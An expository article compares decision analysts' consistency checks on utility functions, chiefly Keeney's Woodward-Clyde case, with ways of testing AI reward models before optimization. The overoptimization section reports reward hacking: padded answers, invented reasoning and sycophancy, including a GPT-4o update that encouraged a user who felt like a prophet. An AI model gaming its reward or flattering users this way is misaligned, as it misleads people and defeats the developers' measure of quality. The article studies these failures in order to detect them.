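# Consistency checks from decision analysis for validating reward models

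## Utility functions, reward models and testing before optimization

Decision analysis is a family of methods for choosing between courses of action when the goals conflict and the results are uncertain. Its practitioners turn a person's answers to questions about their preferences into a formula that scores outcomes, and they test the formula before using it to recommend anything. A consistency check tests whether the person's answers fit together. Developers of AI systems do something similar when they train a reward model, which learns from human or AI judgments to score a system's outputs. They then use the scores to train the system or to select what it produces, which is called optimization. This makes errors in the reward model harmful, because optimizing for high scores tends to lead the system to outputs that are wrongly scored high.

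### How an analyst builds a utility function

Keeney's short survey *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975) divides decision analysis into four steps: structuring the problem, quantifying the uncertainties, quantifying the decision maker's preferences, and evaluating the alternatives. Structuring the problem includes choosing attributes, which are measured aspects of an outcome, such as a firm's yearly profit in thousands of dollars or the length of a chatbot's answer in words.

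Keeney called the third step the "weakest link". Analysts already had simulation models that gave probabilities for the consequences of each option, but preferences got far less care. A team might spend several man-years on a model and hand its report to a decision maker, who would think for perhaps a week before deciding.

A utility function puts those preferences on paper. It is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that higher numbers mean preferred outcomes and, under uncertainty, the option with the higher expected number is the preferred one. The second property follows from axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. With several attributes, the simplest form is a weighted sum:

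u(x) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

Each uᵢ scores one attribute from 0 (worst level) to 1 (best level), and each scaling constant kᵢ sets how much the full range of that attribute counts. The weighted sum is valid only if the decision maker's preferences meet certain conditions, which Keeney wanted analysts to verify with that person.

The analyst finds the numbers by elicitation, which means asking a person structured questions and building the function from the answers. In one of Keeney's own cases, the nurse who ordered blood for Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts cared about two attributes: the percentage of requested blood that the hospital lacked (shortage) and the percentage that passed its legal lifetime unused (outdating). To illustrate such an interview with invented numbers, suppose each percentage runs from 0 to 10. The analyst offers a coin flip between 0% and 10% shortage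 and asks what certain shortage the nurse would find exactly as good. If she says 6%, then 6% gets a utility of 0.5, halfway between worst and best. Next the analyst starts from the worst level of both attributes and asks how far shortage would have to fall to be worth as much as removing all the outdating. If she again says "to 6%", outdating counts half as much as shortage, so the constants are 1/3 for outdating and 2/3 for shortage.

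The formula gives 6% shortage with no outdating a score of 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 = 2/3, and no shortage with 10% outdating also scores 2/3. The nurse's two answers therefore imply that she should find these outcomes equally good. The analyst can ask her whether she does before ordering any blood. If she clearly prefers one, either an earlier answer was off or the weighted sum is the wrong form for her preferences.

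Keeney also describes a more direct test, from Yntema and Klem's study of aircraft landings. They built a utility function for each of twenty US Air Force pilots over cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They then asked each pilot to choose the preferable situation in each of forty pairs, compared the choices with those the pilot's function implied, and judged the match satisfactory.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

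Reward models usually learn from comparisons, because most people can say which of two paragraphs is better but few can say how many points a paragraph deserves. A rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. The developer takes a language model, adds a small output layer that produces one number, and trains the combined model until the chosen responses tend to score higher than the rejected ones.

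The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In the form that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives for reward models, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

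When A and B have equal rewards, the formula gives a probability of 50%. If A scores 2.2 above B, e^−2.2 is about 0.11 and the probability is 1/1.11, or about 90%. Scores of 102.2 and 100 give the same probability as 2.2 and 0, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With a score gap of 2.2 in A's favor, the loss is 0.105 if the rater picks A and 2.3 if the rater picks B. Over many thousands of comparisons, minimizing this loss moves the gaps towards values that match how often raters chose each kind of response.

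Developers now use several forms of reward model:

- A scalar reward model, the kind just described, gives each response a single number without seeing a rival response.
- Some models give one score per attribute, for instance correctness, clarity and length, and a formula combines the scores.
- A rubric lists criteria, often written for one particular prompt, with points for each. A language model marks which criteria the response meets and the points add up. A medical rubric might give five points for naming a dangerous drug interaction and one for plain wording.
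- A generative judge is a language model, prompted or trained, that scores responses or says which of two is better, often with a written explanation.

A rubric with point weights is a weighted sum like those used in decision analysis, with the points as scaling constants. Its author usually chooses the points directly instead of deriving them from someone's answers to trade-off questions. A judge that compares pairs is less constrained than a scalar reward model. It can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible when each option has a single score.

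### How the score is used

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the system itself unchanged. The system writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning does change it. The system writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, this process can drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

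objective = reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To calculate it here, we take the natural logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability after training to its probability before, then average over the responses the trained system writes. A response that has become ten times as likely contributes ln 10, or about 2.3, to this average. The weight λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence.

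*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the solution to this problem. The ideal trained system multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(reward/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With λ = 1, a reward gap of 2.2 in A's favor multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about nine. With λ = 0.5, the same gap multiplies the ratio by about eighty. The size of a reward gap therefore affects the result, as well as its direction.

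KL divergence also allows a rough comparison with best-of-n, where it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses moves the output about 5.9 units from the starting model, and choosing the best of 60,000 moves it only about 10.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization means pushing reward so high that true quality falls while the score still rises. Later work builds on the measurement of this effect by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality with human raters would have taken an enormous number of labels, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

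The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly errors reduce it. In the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and past d = α/β the selected responses are worse than the starting model's unaided responses. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. In their experiments, the KL penalty acted like stopping the training early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance, though they warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

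Gao and colleagues considered what would happen if the reward model's score were the true score plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Selecting hard on the score would select partly for noise. With equal variances, half of each apparent gain would be real, so true quality would keep rising, but more slowly than the score. It did not keep rising, so they concluded that either the noise was less well-behaved or something other than noise was at work. A reward model that systematically overrates some type of response would fit the second explanation, and a well-chosen question might expose such an error before optimization.

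The obvious weakness of the experiment is that it used another reward model as the "truth". Some evidence does come from human data. Lambert describes an earlier experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of human preference data in two, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second.

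Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the KL divergence allowed, whichever is smaller. Optimizing beyond what the data support adds nothing and risks a decline. Taken at face value, this relationship implies that doubling the gain available from a thousand comparisons would take about a trillion of them. Because collecting more labels of the same sort brings such slow improvement, there is reason to look for errors by other means.

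A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that overoptimization also occurs without reinforcement learning, both in best-of-n selection and in methods that train directly on comparisons with no separate reward model. Symptoms of overoptimization include padded answers, invented reasoning and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so sycophantic that it encouraged a user who reported feeling like a god and a prophet.

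However, a flawed reward model does not always produce the rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score. The constant makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so best-of-n selection does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour responses that optimization can reach.

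### Where the parallel holds and where it breaks

The analyst and the reward modeller both fit a function to a limited number of human answers, then rely on it to rank outcomes that nobody judged. The pilots' forty pairs also have a counterpart in reward modelling, where the usual test is to hold back some comparisons from training and count how often the model agrees with them. Lambert, in a lecture, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, put typical agreement between reward models and people at roughly 60 to 75%, and doubted that such a test would reveal conflicts within the data. The test also gives little information about responses unlike any in the data, which optimization tends to produce.

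The parallel is weakest over whose preferences the function describes. The nurse was one person, and when two of her answers clashed, the analyst could ask which she meant. A reward model usually pools the choices of many raters, and Rawat points out that this pooling applies a hidden rule for weighing people against each other. It also loses information. If 60 raters in 100 always prefer A and the other 40 always prefer B, the best-fitting reward gap under the Bradley-Terry formula is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. One rater who picks A six times in ten produces the same gap. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether the raters disagreed or were individually unsure, and the raters are often no longer available to ask.

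Utility functions and reward models also differ in how they are used once built. An analyst applies a utility function to a short list of alternatives, such as a few plans for Mexico City's airports in one of Keeney's cases, and varies the uncertain numbers to see whether the recommendation changes. A person who knows the problem can then object to the top-ranked alternative. An optimizer may query a reward model millions of times, on responses that no one will read, and it keeps whatever scores well. An error too small or too rare to affect a choice between a few airport plans can therefore determine which responses the optimizer keeps.

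A reward model can be tested more extensively than a person, who tires of questions and remembers earlier answers. It can score a hundred thousand test responses overnight. The tester can rewrite an answer, lengthen it, or trade a little accuracy for a little clarity, and see how the score changes. A scalar model has no list of attributes to inspect, so the tester has to build responses that differ in one attribute and little else. Passing such tests would not prove the scores right, since a model can be consistently wrong, but a failure would identify a specific place where the score cannot be trusted.

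Researchers have seldom deliberately applied decision analysts' consistency checks to reward models. For some checks, they have run closely related tests on reward models under other names. They have tried others only on people or language models, and for the rest, the link to reward models is so far only an analogy. The remaining question is which checks, run before optimization, would catch the errors that optimization later exploits.

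## How one utility function was checked: the Woodward-Clyde case

Woodward-Clyde Consultants was a holding firm for several engineering consultancies. They designed earth dams, looked for sites for nuclear power plants and studied the effects of pipelines, and in 1973 they took in about $25 million in fees. Senior professionals on the staff owned all the shares. In 1972 the chairman, Richard Woodward, asked a planning committee for a long-range plan with "quantified objectives", and over the next two years the firm turned its goals into a utility function. Keeney's *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975) gives many of the questions and answers, so readers can follow the checks one at a time.

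Keeney worked as a consultant to the firm with Keshavan Nair, a vice-president of one of the consultancies and a member of the committee. Nair was also the first person whose preferences they measured. He therefore knew what consistent answers would look like, so agreement among his answers is weaker evidence than it would be from someone new to the theory.

### The weighted sum of 1972

The first committee divided the firm's overall purpose into twelve attributes and gave them weights that summed to 1, with half the total for financial growth and half for growth in professional capabilities. The scope of services offered had the largest weight, 0.15. Retained earnings, the profit kept in the firm as a percentage of fees, had a weight of 0.12, and the staff's formal training had 0.075.

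For each attribute, the committee drew up a scale from 0 to 1 and marked the firm's present position and the best it could realistically reach. It measured the firm's shortfall by multiplying the gap between these two positions by the attribute's weight. For example, retained earnings had a weight of 0.12, so if the firm stood at 0.4 and could reach 0.9 (invented positions), the shortfall would be 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06. The committee ranked the twelve shortfalls and recommended policies for closing them.

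Keeney lists four shortcomings of this version:

- The committee set the weights without explicitly considering the range of each attribute. A weight of 0.12 for retained earnings between 0 and 8% of fees is a different judgment from 0.12 for a range of 0 to 4%, where each percentage point would count twice as much.
- Members estimated each scale directly and separately from the others.
- The result was a value function, which ranks certain outcomes but need not rank gambles correctly. The committee could not properly use it to judge a policy with uncertain results.
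- A weighted sum gave no help in finding overlaps. Two attributes that partly measure the same thing each collect their full weight.

Someone writing a rubric for a language model can easily repeat the first of these mistakes by giving five points for accuracy and one for style without deciding how bad the worst answer could be on either. The committee and the board still thought the weighted sum was a big improvement on goals stated only in words, and Keeney and Nair started from it.

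### Repairing the attributes

They first asked whether there was a better measure for each attribute. For instance, the 1972 measure of relevant experience recorded how much experience the staff had at a given moment. The firm was growing by about 20% a year and cared more about adding experience, so the new measure was the percentage of fees spent on gaining it.

Formal training needed a different correction. The committee had counted a bachelor's degree as 1, a master's as 2 and a doctorate as 3, and had named a staff average of 2.25 as ideal. Keeney and Nair tabulated the mixes of staff that would produce each average. If a quarter of the professionals had only a bachelor's degree, an average of 2.25 would require at least half of them to have doctorates. That seemed too many for an engineering consultancy, and they later settled on 2.1. Working out what staff the average implied was enough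 to find the mistake, without any questions about gambles or trade-offs.

Next they tested whether they could treat the attributes separately. The analyst picks two attributes and asks how much of one the person would give up for more of the other, then changes the levels of the remaining attributes and asks again. If the answer changes, a weighted sum cannot represent the person's preferences, because in a weighted sum the trade-off between two attributes never depends on a third. Most pairs passed, but three cases were problematic.

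One attribute, the "ability to attract shareholder investment", was meant to cover whether senior staff would want to invest in the firm and whether they could afford to. The committee decided that retained earnings already covered the first and that salaries and incentive pay covered the second, so it dropped the attribute, which had carried a weight of 0.08 in 1972.

Keeney and Nair found a deeper problem with pay. They had considered replacing the single attribute for base salary with separate attributes for senior principals, for junior principals and associates, and for candidates for associate. They asked how much in retained earnings the firm should give up to raise the candidates' pay, and the answer depended on what the other two groups were getting. If those groups received large raises, it seemed reasonable to sacrifice more to bring the candidates up to a comparable level than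 if everyone's raises were small. The reason was equity, which depends on how the three raises compare and so can't be captured by any one attribute alone.

Keeney and Nair kept one overall salary attribute instead of building a small separate formula for the three pay levels, because committee members could bear equity in mind when they used it. This was simpler, but it left the people reading the results to judge equity. A firm's directors can do that, whereas an automated optimizer given only the overall figure could reach it with large raises for one group and none for another.

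The third case was incentive pay, which overlapped in purpose with base salary. Salary rewarded competent normal work and incentive pay rewarded extra effort, so after considerable checking they treated the overlap as small enough to ignore. They also merged two retirement-plan attributes that served the same goal, which left ten in all.

### The gambles on retained earnings

Once the attributes were settled, Keeney measured how Nair valued different levels of each one. For retained earnings, he set the utility of 0% at 0 and the utility of 8% at 1. He found utilities in between by asking Nair for certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure outcome that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. Each gamble was a coin flip, so the utility of Nair's answer had to be the average of the utilities of the two results.

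| Coin flip between | Nair's certainty equivalent | Utility this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 8% | 2% | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 |
| 0% and 2% | 0.75% | (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25 |
| 2% and 8% | 4% | (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 |
| 4% and 8% | 5.5% | (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875 |

Nair was strongly averse to risk. A coin flip between 0% and 8% averages 4%, and he would have settled for a certain 2%.

Any reasonable set of answers would have produced a curve, as these did, so the curve was checked with a further question whose answer it already predicted. Nair compared 4% for certain with a gamble giving a 0.75 chance of 8% and a 0.25 chance of nothing, and found them equally good. The gamble's expected utility is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, which matches the utility of 4% in the table.

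The agreement is informative because the two methods reach 0.75 differently. The table uses two coin flips, with 2% as an intermediate value, while the check uses only the ends of the range and a probability other than one half. If Nair had insisted on a 0.85 chance of 8%, the utility of 4% would have been 0.75 by one method and 0.85 by the other, and Keeney would have had to go back over the questions with him.

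Keeney and Nair had planned to use gambles covering formal training averages from 1 to 3, but once they started, they saw that the firm could not exist in anything like its present form with an average below 1.3 or above 2.7. They narrowed the range to 1.5–2.5 so that Nair had to judge only firms he could imagine running.

### Weights that added up to 4.505

The next step was to assess the scaling constants. Nair imagined all ten attributes at their worst levels and chose the one he would most like to move to its best. He picked retained earnings first and formal training second, and continued until he had ranked all ten. In 1972 formal training had tied for seventh. It is hard to say how much of its rise came from the better method, since the ranges of several attributes had changed and one person was now answering instead of a committee.

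A ranking does not show how far apart the constants are, so Nair also answered trade-off questions about nine pairs of attributes. One of them concerned retained earnings and the retirement plan. With the plan's assets growing at 30% a year, the best level, and retained earnings at 0%, he had one outcome to consider. In the other, the retirement plan was at its worst level, and he had to say how high retained earnings would need to be to make up for it. He said 3%. On his fitted curve 3% has a utility of 0.66, so, writing k₁ for the constant on retained earnings and k₂ for the one on the retirement plan:

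k₂ × 1 = k₁ × 0.66

The full range of the retirement plan therefore counted about two-thirds as much as the full range of retained earnings. Because the answers to the independence questions had supported independence, Keeney did not need to specify the levels of the other eight attributes.

Nine such trade-off answers are just enough to fix the ratios among ten constants, so none is left to check the others. The earlier ranking gave a rough check, since it would have contradicted any answer that put two constants in the opposite order, but it would not have revealed an error that left the order unchanged. Keeney could have checked the constants more closely with a tenth trade-off, between two attributes already linked through others.

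The ratios did not determine the absolute size of the constants. To find it, Keeney offered Nair a choice between a certain outcome, with retained earnings at 8% and everything else at its worst, and a gamble that put all ten attributes at their best with probability π and all ten at their worst otherwise. By trial and error, they found that Nair was indifferent at π = 0.67. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.67, so k₁ is 0.67 and k₂ is 0.66 × 0.67, or about 0.44. The ten constants added up to 4.505.

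In a weighted sum the constants must add up to 1, because the outcome with every attribute at its best has to score 1. Nair's add up to 4.505. Given the ratios he had already stated, a weighted sum would require k₁ to be 0.67/4.505, or about 0.15. Nair should then have given up the certain 8% for a 15% chance of getting every attribute at its best, but he wanted a 67% chance.

Keeney used a multiplicative formula instead, which theory allows when certain independence conditions hold:

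1 + k·u(x) = [1 + k·k₁u₁(x₁)] × [1 + k·k₂u₂(x₂)] × … × [1 + k·k₁₀u₁₀(x₁₀)]

The extra constant k is set so that the best outcome scores 1. Because the other constants have such a large total, k is just above −1, which means that each further success adds less when others are already in place. If retained earnings and the retirement plan are at their best and everything else is at its worst, the simple sum gives 0.67 + 0.44 = 1.11, which exceeds the maximum of 1. The multiplicative formula subtracts roughly 0.67 × 0.44 from that sum and gives about 0.82.

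The committee could explain this pattern. Its members felt that a firm with high retained earnings could "take care of" most other things later by spending the money on them. But their confidence depended on how long the firm would have to wait, since it can make up for one bad year of salaries or training in the next, but five bad years do lasting damage. When Keeney and Nair treated each outcome as a single year, Nair's probability was 0.75. When they treated it as an average over three years, it was 0.67. Neither answer was a mistake, because the attributes did not specify a time period and the answer depended on which one Nair had in mind. Keeney and Nair adopted the three-year version.

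### Showing people what their answers imply

All ten constants depended on the 0.67, and a different probability would have rescaled them together. This answer could not contradict the others, because k adjusts to fit any probability between 0 and 1. It also came from the hardest question in the interview. Keeney and Sicherman (1975), in *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives*, explain that people usually find the extreme levels of an attribute very difficult to judge, and that this kind of question is even harder because it changes every attribute at once. Analysts asked it anyway because it kept the algebra simple enough to do by hand.

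Keeney addressed this by trying other probabilities and calculating what each would imply about choices Nair had not yet considered. One such choice was between the all-or-nothing gamble and a middling firm, with each attribute at the level where that attribute's own utility is 0.5. Nair's constants give the middling firm a score of at least 0.92. To be consistent, he should therefore prefer that firm to a gamble with a 90% chance of the best possible firm and a 10% chance of the worst. Some people would find that too cautious and want to change their earlier answer, but Nair studied the implications and kept 0.67.

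The calculations came from MUFCAP, a program that Keeney and Sicherman describe. It was built for this kind of review. One command computed the certainty equivalent of any gamble on a single attribute, so the user could check whether the fitted curve gave sensible results. Another drew curves through combinations of two attributes that the formula scored equally, and if those combinations did not look equally good, the user could change the constants until they did. A third took a new pair of outcomes that the user found equally good and calculated the factor by which all the constants would have to change to agree with it. A factor of 1 meant the new answer fitted the old ones. Analysts could use this third command to test an answer like Nair's 0.67 independently, with outcomes that did not have to lie at the extremes.

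Woodward-Clyde soon used the same approach on a real choice among nine possible sites for a nuclear power plant in the Pacific Northwest. Keeney and Nair describe the study in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* (1977), edited by Bell, Keeney and Raiffa. This time the team answered more trade-off questions than it needed, and the extra answers agreed closely with the rest. Checking the scales for environmental and social harm led the team to revise some of its original answers. The six constants summed to only 1.152, so a weighted sum would have been a fair approximation. When the team varied the constants without changing their order, the four best sites kept their ranks.

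### The order of the checks and what each exposed

The order of the steps matters because each relies on the one before. Keeney needed the curve from the gambles to turn "3% of fees" into 0.66, and a trade-off between two attributes has a single answer only if the other attributes do not affect it.

| Step | Check | What it exposed at Woodward-Clyde |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restate each measure in concrete terms | An ideal training level that implied too many doctorates, and a measure of experience that missed its growth |
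| 2 | Ask whether trade-offs change with the other attributes | A redundant attribute, and a concern for equity that separate pay scores would have missed |
| 3 | Pose gambles on one attribute, with at least one to spare | No conflict on retained earnings, but an unrealistic range for training |
| 4 | Ask for trade-offs between pairs | No errors that Keeney reports, though only an answer that broke the earlier ranking would have stood out |
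| 5 | Ask for one probability and add up the constants | The wrong formula, and outcomes with no stated time period |
| 6 | Calculate what the answers imply elsewhere | Nothing that made Nair change his mind |
| 7 | Repeat the assessment with other people | Minor differences, which the committee settled |

In the last step, Nair himself took each member of the 1974 committee through the independence questions, the gambles and the scaling constants. The numbers Keeney published include the minor changes that resulted, so they describe a consensus and not only Nair's own preferences. Such small changes are reassuring, but less so when the interviewer is a colleague whose own answers are the starting point. Keeney does not report asking Nair the whole set of questions again after a delay, so the case shows little about how consistent one person's answers would have been over time.

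All these checks were run on people, and researchers still test fitted utility functions on people by asking questions that were not used in the fitting. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), each participant answered ten more random questions after the fitting. A weighted sum predicted 93.6% of the answers correctly, excluding pairs whose scores were within 0.1 of each other. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies a related test to language models. It tests whether one utility function can account for both the values a model gives to single items and the differences it reports between pairs. Applying the whole Woodward-Clyde sequence to a reward model remains a proposal by analogy.

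The firm used its utility function mainly to help people talk to each other. According to Keeney's survey of the field, the aim was to find disagreements and suggest new options, not to make a particular decision. Keeney also wrote that the board would not "blindly make decisions" with it. One participant said, "I've had to make trade-off decisions like this all my life", and added that the process had always been somewhat fuzzy before. When the firm reorganized in late 1974, many directors went through the list of attributes and judged for themselves whether the new structure would improve the firm's performance on them.

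## What consistency can and cannot show

"Consistency" can refer to three comparisons. A tester can compare a reward model's scores with each other, for instance by scoring the same answer in two wordings. An analyst can compare a person's answers with each other, as Keeney did when he checked Nair's answers about retained earnings against a further gamble. Either can also count how often the function's scores agree with the person's choices.

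The right repair depends on the kind of failure. If a reward model gives different scores to two responses that ought to be equally good, at least one score is wrong, and the developer has to fix the model. If a person's answers contradict each other, retraining won't help, because no function can fit them all. The person may have made a mistake, misread the question or never had a settled preference. When Nair gave 0.75 for outcomes lasting one year and 0.67 for three, the remedy was to state the period. If the model and the person disagree, either may be wrong.

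Suppose a rater picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. A scalar reward model has to put the three in some order, and any order contradicts at least one of these choices, so even the best model matches only two of the three. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies voting theory to reward models, describes how majority preferences can form such a cycle even when every rater is consistent. If three raters rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A developer who sees only the pooled choices cannot tell whether they came from this group or from one inconsistent rater.

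### Axioms that any single score satisfies

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory rests on axioms, which are conditions that a person's preferences should meet:

- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still does so after both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.
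- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A scalar reward model meets the first two before anyone has trained it. One of any two numbers is larger, or they are equal, and numbers always fall into an order. If we value gambles by their expected reward, the other two follow as well. Mixing A and B with outcome C, where p is the chance of keeping the original option, gives these values:

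p·r(A) + (1 − p)·r(C) and p·r(B) + (1 − p)·r(C)

For independence, mixing A and B with the same chance of C adds the same amount to both expected scores, so A stays ahead exactly when r(A) is greater than r(B). For continuity, if A, B and C score 10, 4 and 0, a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C has the same expected score as B. A scalar model with random weights would pass all four tests, so we learn nothing about a scalar model from its passing them.

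The tests are informative about people and generative judges because neither has to assign one number to each option. Some judges that compare pairs produce cycles. People may also fail completeness for good reasons. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves questioned this axiom. Someone comparing a faster drive with a safer one may be unwilling to call either better or to call them equal. Developers commonly discard such pairs. Drago and colleagues instead propose a model that lets the person answer "incomparable", because that answer reveals where two objectives conflict. A scalar model scores both drives anyway, and the two scores don't show that the person declined to choose.

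A score can also satisfy every axiom and still rank gambles badly. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use the example of a self-driving car that earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Most people would rather leave the car parked. The reward is a consistent utility function, but it describes someone who would accept a crash risk of up to one in six to make the trip.

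### From coherence to correctness

A reward equal to the number of words in the response gives a complete and transitive order, and its expected value satisfies independence and continuity. It gives the same response the same score every time. It also passes tests of whether attributes can be scored separately, since the value of an extra word never depends on accuracy or tone. But best-of-n selection with this reward would pick the longest answer.

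The reasoning that would take us from coherence to correctness has four steps:

1. The person's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. Some utility function therefore represents them.
3. The reward model's scores also satisfy the axioms.
4. The reward model therefore represents the person's preferences.

The fourth step does not follow. The first two steps establish that the person has a utility function, and the third establishes that the reward model is one, but nothing shows that the two match. Ten responses can be ranked without ties in 3,628,800 ways, and every one of those rankings is coherent. The third step is true of any scalar score, so it can hardly identify the right one. The first step is also doubtful, because some people decline to compare and groups can have majority cycles. The argument needs a further premise, that the scores match this person's judgments, and evidence for it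 has to come from comparing the two.

A failed consistency check proves that something is wrong even when nobody knows the right score. Suppose a tester swaps two items in a list whose order doesn't matter, and the score drops from 3.1 to 1.4. If both versions deserve the same score, at least one of the two scores is off by 0.85 or more, whatever the right score is. The test needs no new human ratings, and a developer can run it on as many responses as the model can score.

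However, the scores 3.1 and 1.4 are inconsistent only under the tester's rule that the order of the items makes no difference. Every informative check on a scalar model depends on some such rule and is only as reliable as that rule. The word-count reward satisfies all the axioms but fails once a tester adds the rule that padding does not improve an answer.

### What comparisons leave open

Even a reward model that predicted every human comparison perfectly would not have a unique set of scores. In the usual data, a rater compares two responses to the same prompt. Suppose we add a constant to every score for a given prompt:

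new score(prompt, response) = old score(prompt, response) + c(prompt)

Adding the same constant to the scores of both responses to a prompt leaves their difference unchanged, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the same probabilities. Suppose two answers to a cooking question score 5 and 3, and two answers to a tax question score 2 and 1. Raising the tax scores to 12 and 11 puts the worse tax answer above the better cooking answer without changing the predicted preferences within either pair.

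Raw scores are therefore not comparable across prompts. A system that averages 4 on cooking prompts and 1.5 on tax prompts is not necessarily worse at tax, and a filter that keeps every response scoring above 3 may only be selecting prompts with large constants. The constant does not affect optimization within a prompt. Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, and in reinforcement learning the constant multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized into probabilities.

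Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data leave undetermined, even in unlimited amounts. They studied agents that act step by step and collect reward along the way. Imagine three complete runs with true total rewards of 0, 1 and 10:

| Data about complete runs | What can still vary |
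|---|---|
| Choices with no mistakes | Possibly everything except the order: totals of 0, 1 and 2 give the same choices |
| Preferences among gambles | One constant added to all totals, and the size of the unit |
| Choices with Bradley-Terry noise | One constant added to all totals |

A rater's error rate can reveal how much better one run is than another. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry formula picks the better run 73% of the time when it is ahead by 1 and 99.99% of the time when it is ahead by 9, whereas a rater who never errs picks it every time in both cases. Skalse and colleagues stress that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. If real raters err in some other pattern, the gaps in a fitted reward model partly reflect the developer's assumption about mistakes.

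The constant in the table is the same for every run because people in that setting can compare runs with different starting points. When raters only compare responses to the same prompt, their comparisons leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt. Muslimani and colleagues prove a related result about reward shaping, a technique that speeds up learning by adding a bonus at each step. The bonus is the discounted "potential" of the next state minus the potential of the current one, and the developer may choose any potential for each state. Over an endless run, the bonuses cancel except for the starting state's potential, which is subtracted from the total. Shaping therefore preserves the order of runs that start in the same state, but some choice of potentials will reverse the order of runs that don't. If we treat the prompt as the starting state, its potential corresponds to the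 prompt's constant.

As Halpern and colleagues explain, pooled comparisons also don't determine how much a group as a whole would gain from one response over another. Suppose a quarter of raters value A above B by 10 units and always pick it, while the rest value B above A by 0.69 units and pick A one time in three. A then wins 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 50% of comparisons. It would also win 50% if nobody cared either way. The fitted reward gap is zero in both cases, but in the first case the average rater gains about 2 units from A over B, assuming we can compare units between people.

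### Dominance and unanimity

One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The dominance check tests whether the dominant response gets the higher score. It requires no scaling constants, because people who weigh accuracy and clarity very differently will still prefer a response that is better on both. Keeney eliminates dominated alternatives before considering trade-offs, because among the alternatives that remain, gaining on one objective means losing on another.

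Nair's utility function passed the check automatically, because its formula rises whenever any single attribute improves. Reward models trained on text are not guaranteed to pass. To run the check, a tester might insert one factual error into a good answer, change nothing else, and see whether the score falls. The word-count reward fails whenever the error makes the answer longer. Changing nothing else is difficult, because an edit that makes an answer less accurate may also change its tone or length.

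With many raters, the equivalent of dominance is unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers A to B, A should score higher. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, connect the two by treating each written principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, as a voter. If unanimity fails in this setting, a response can be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward.

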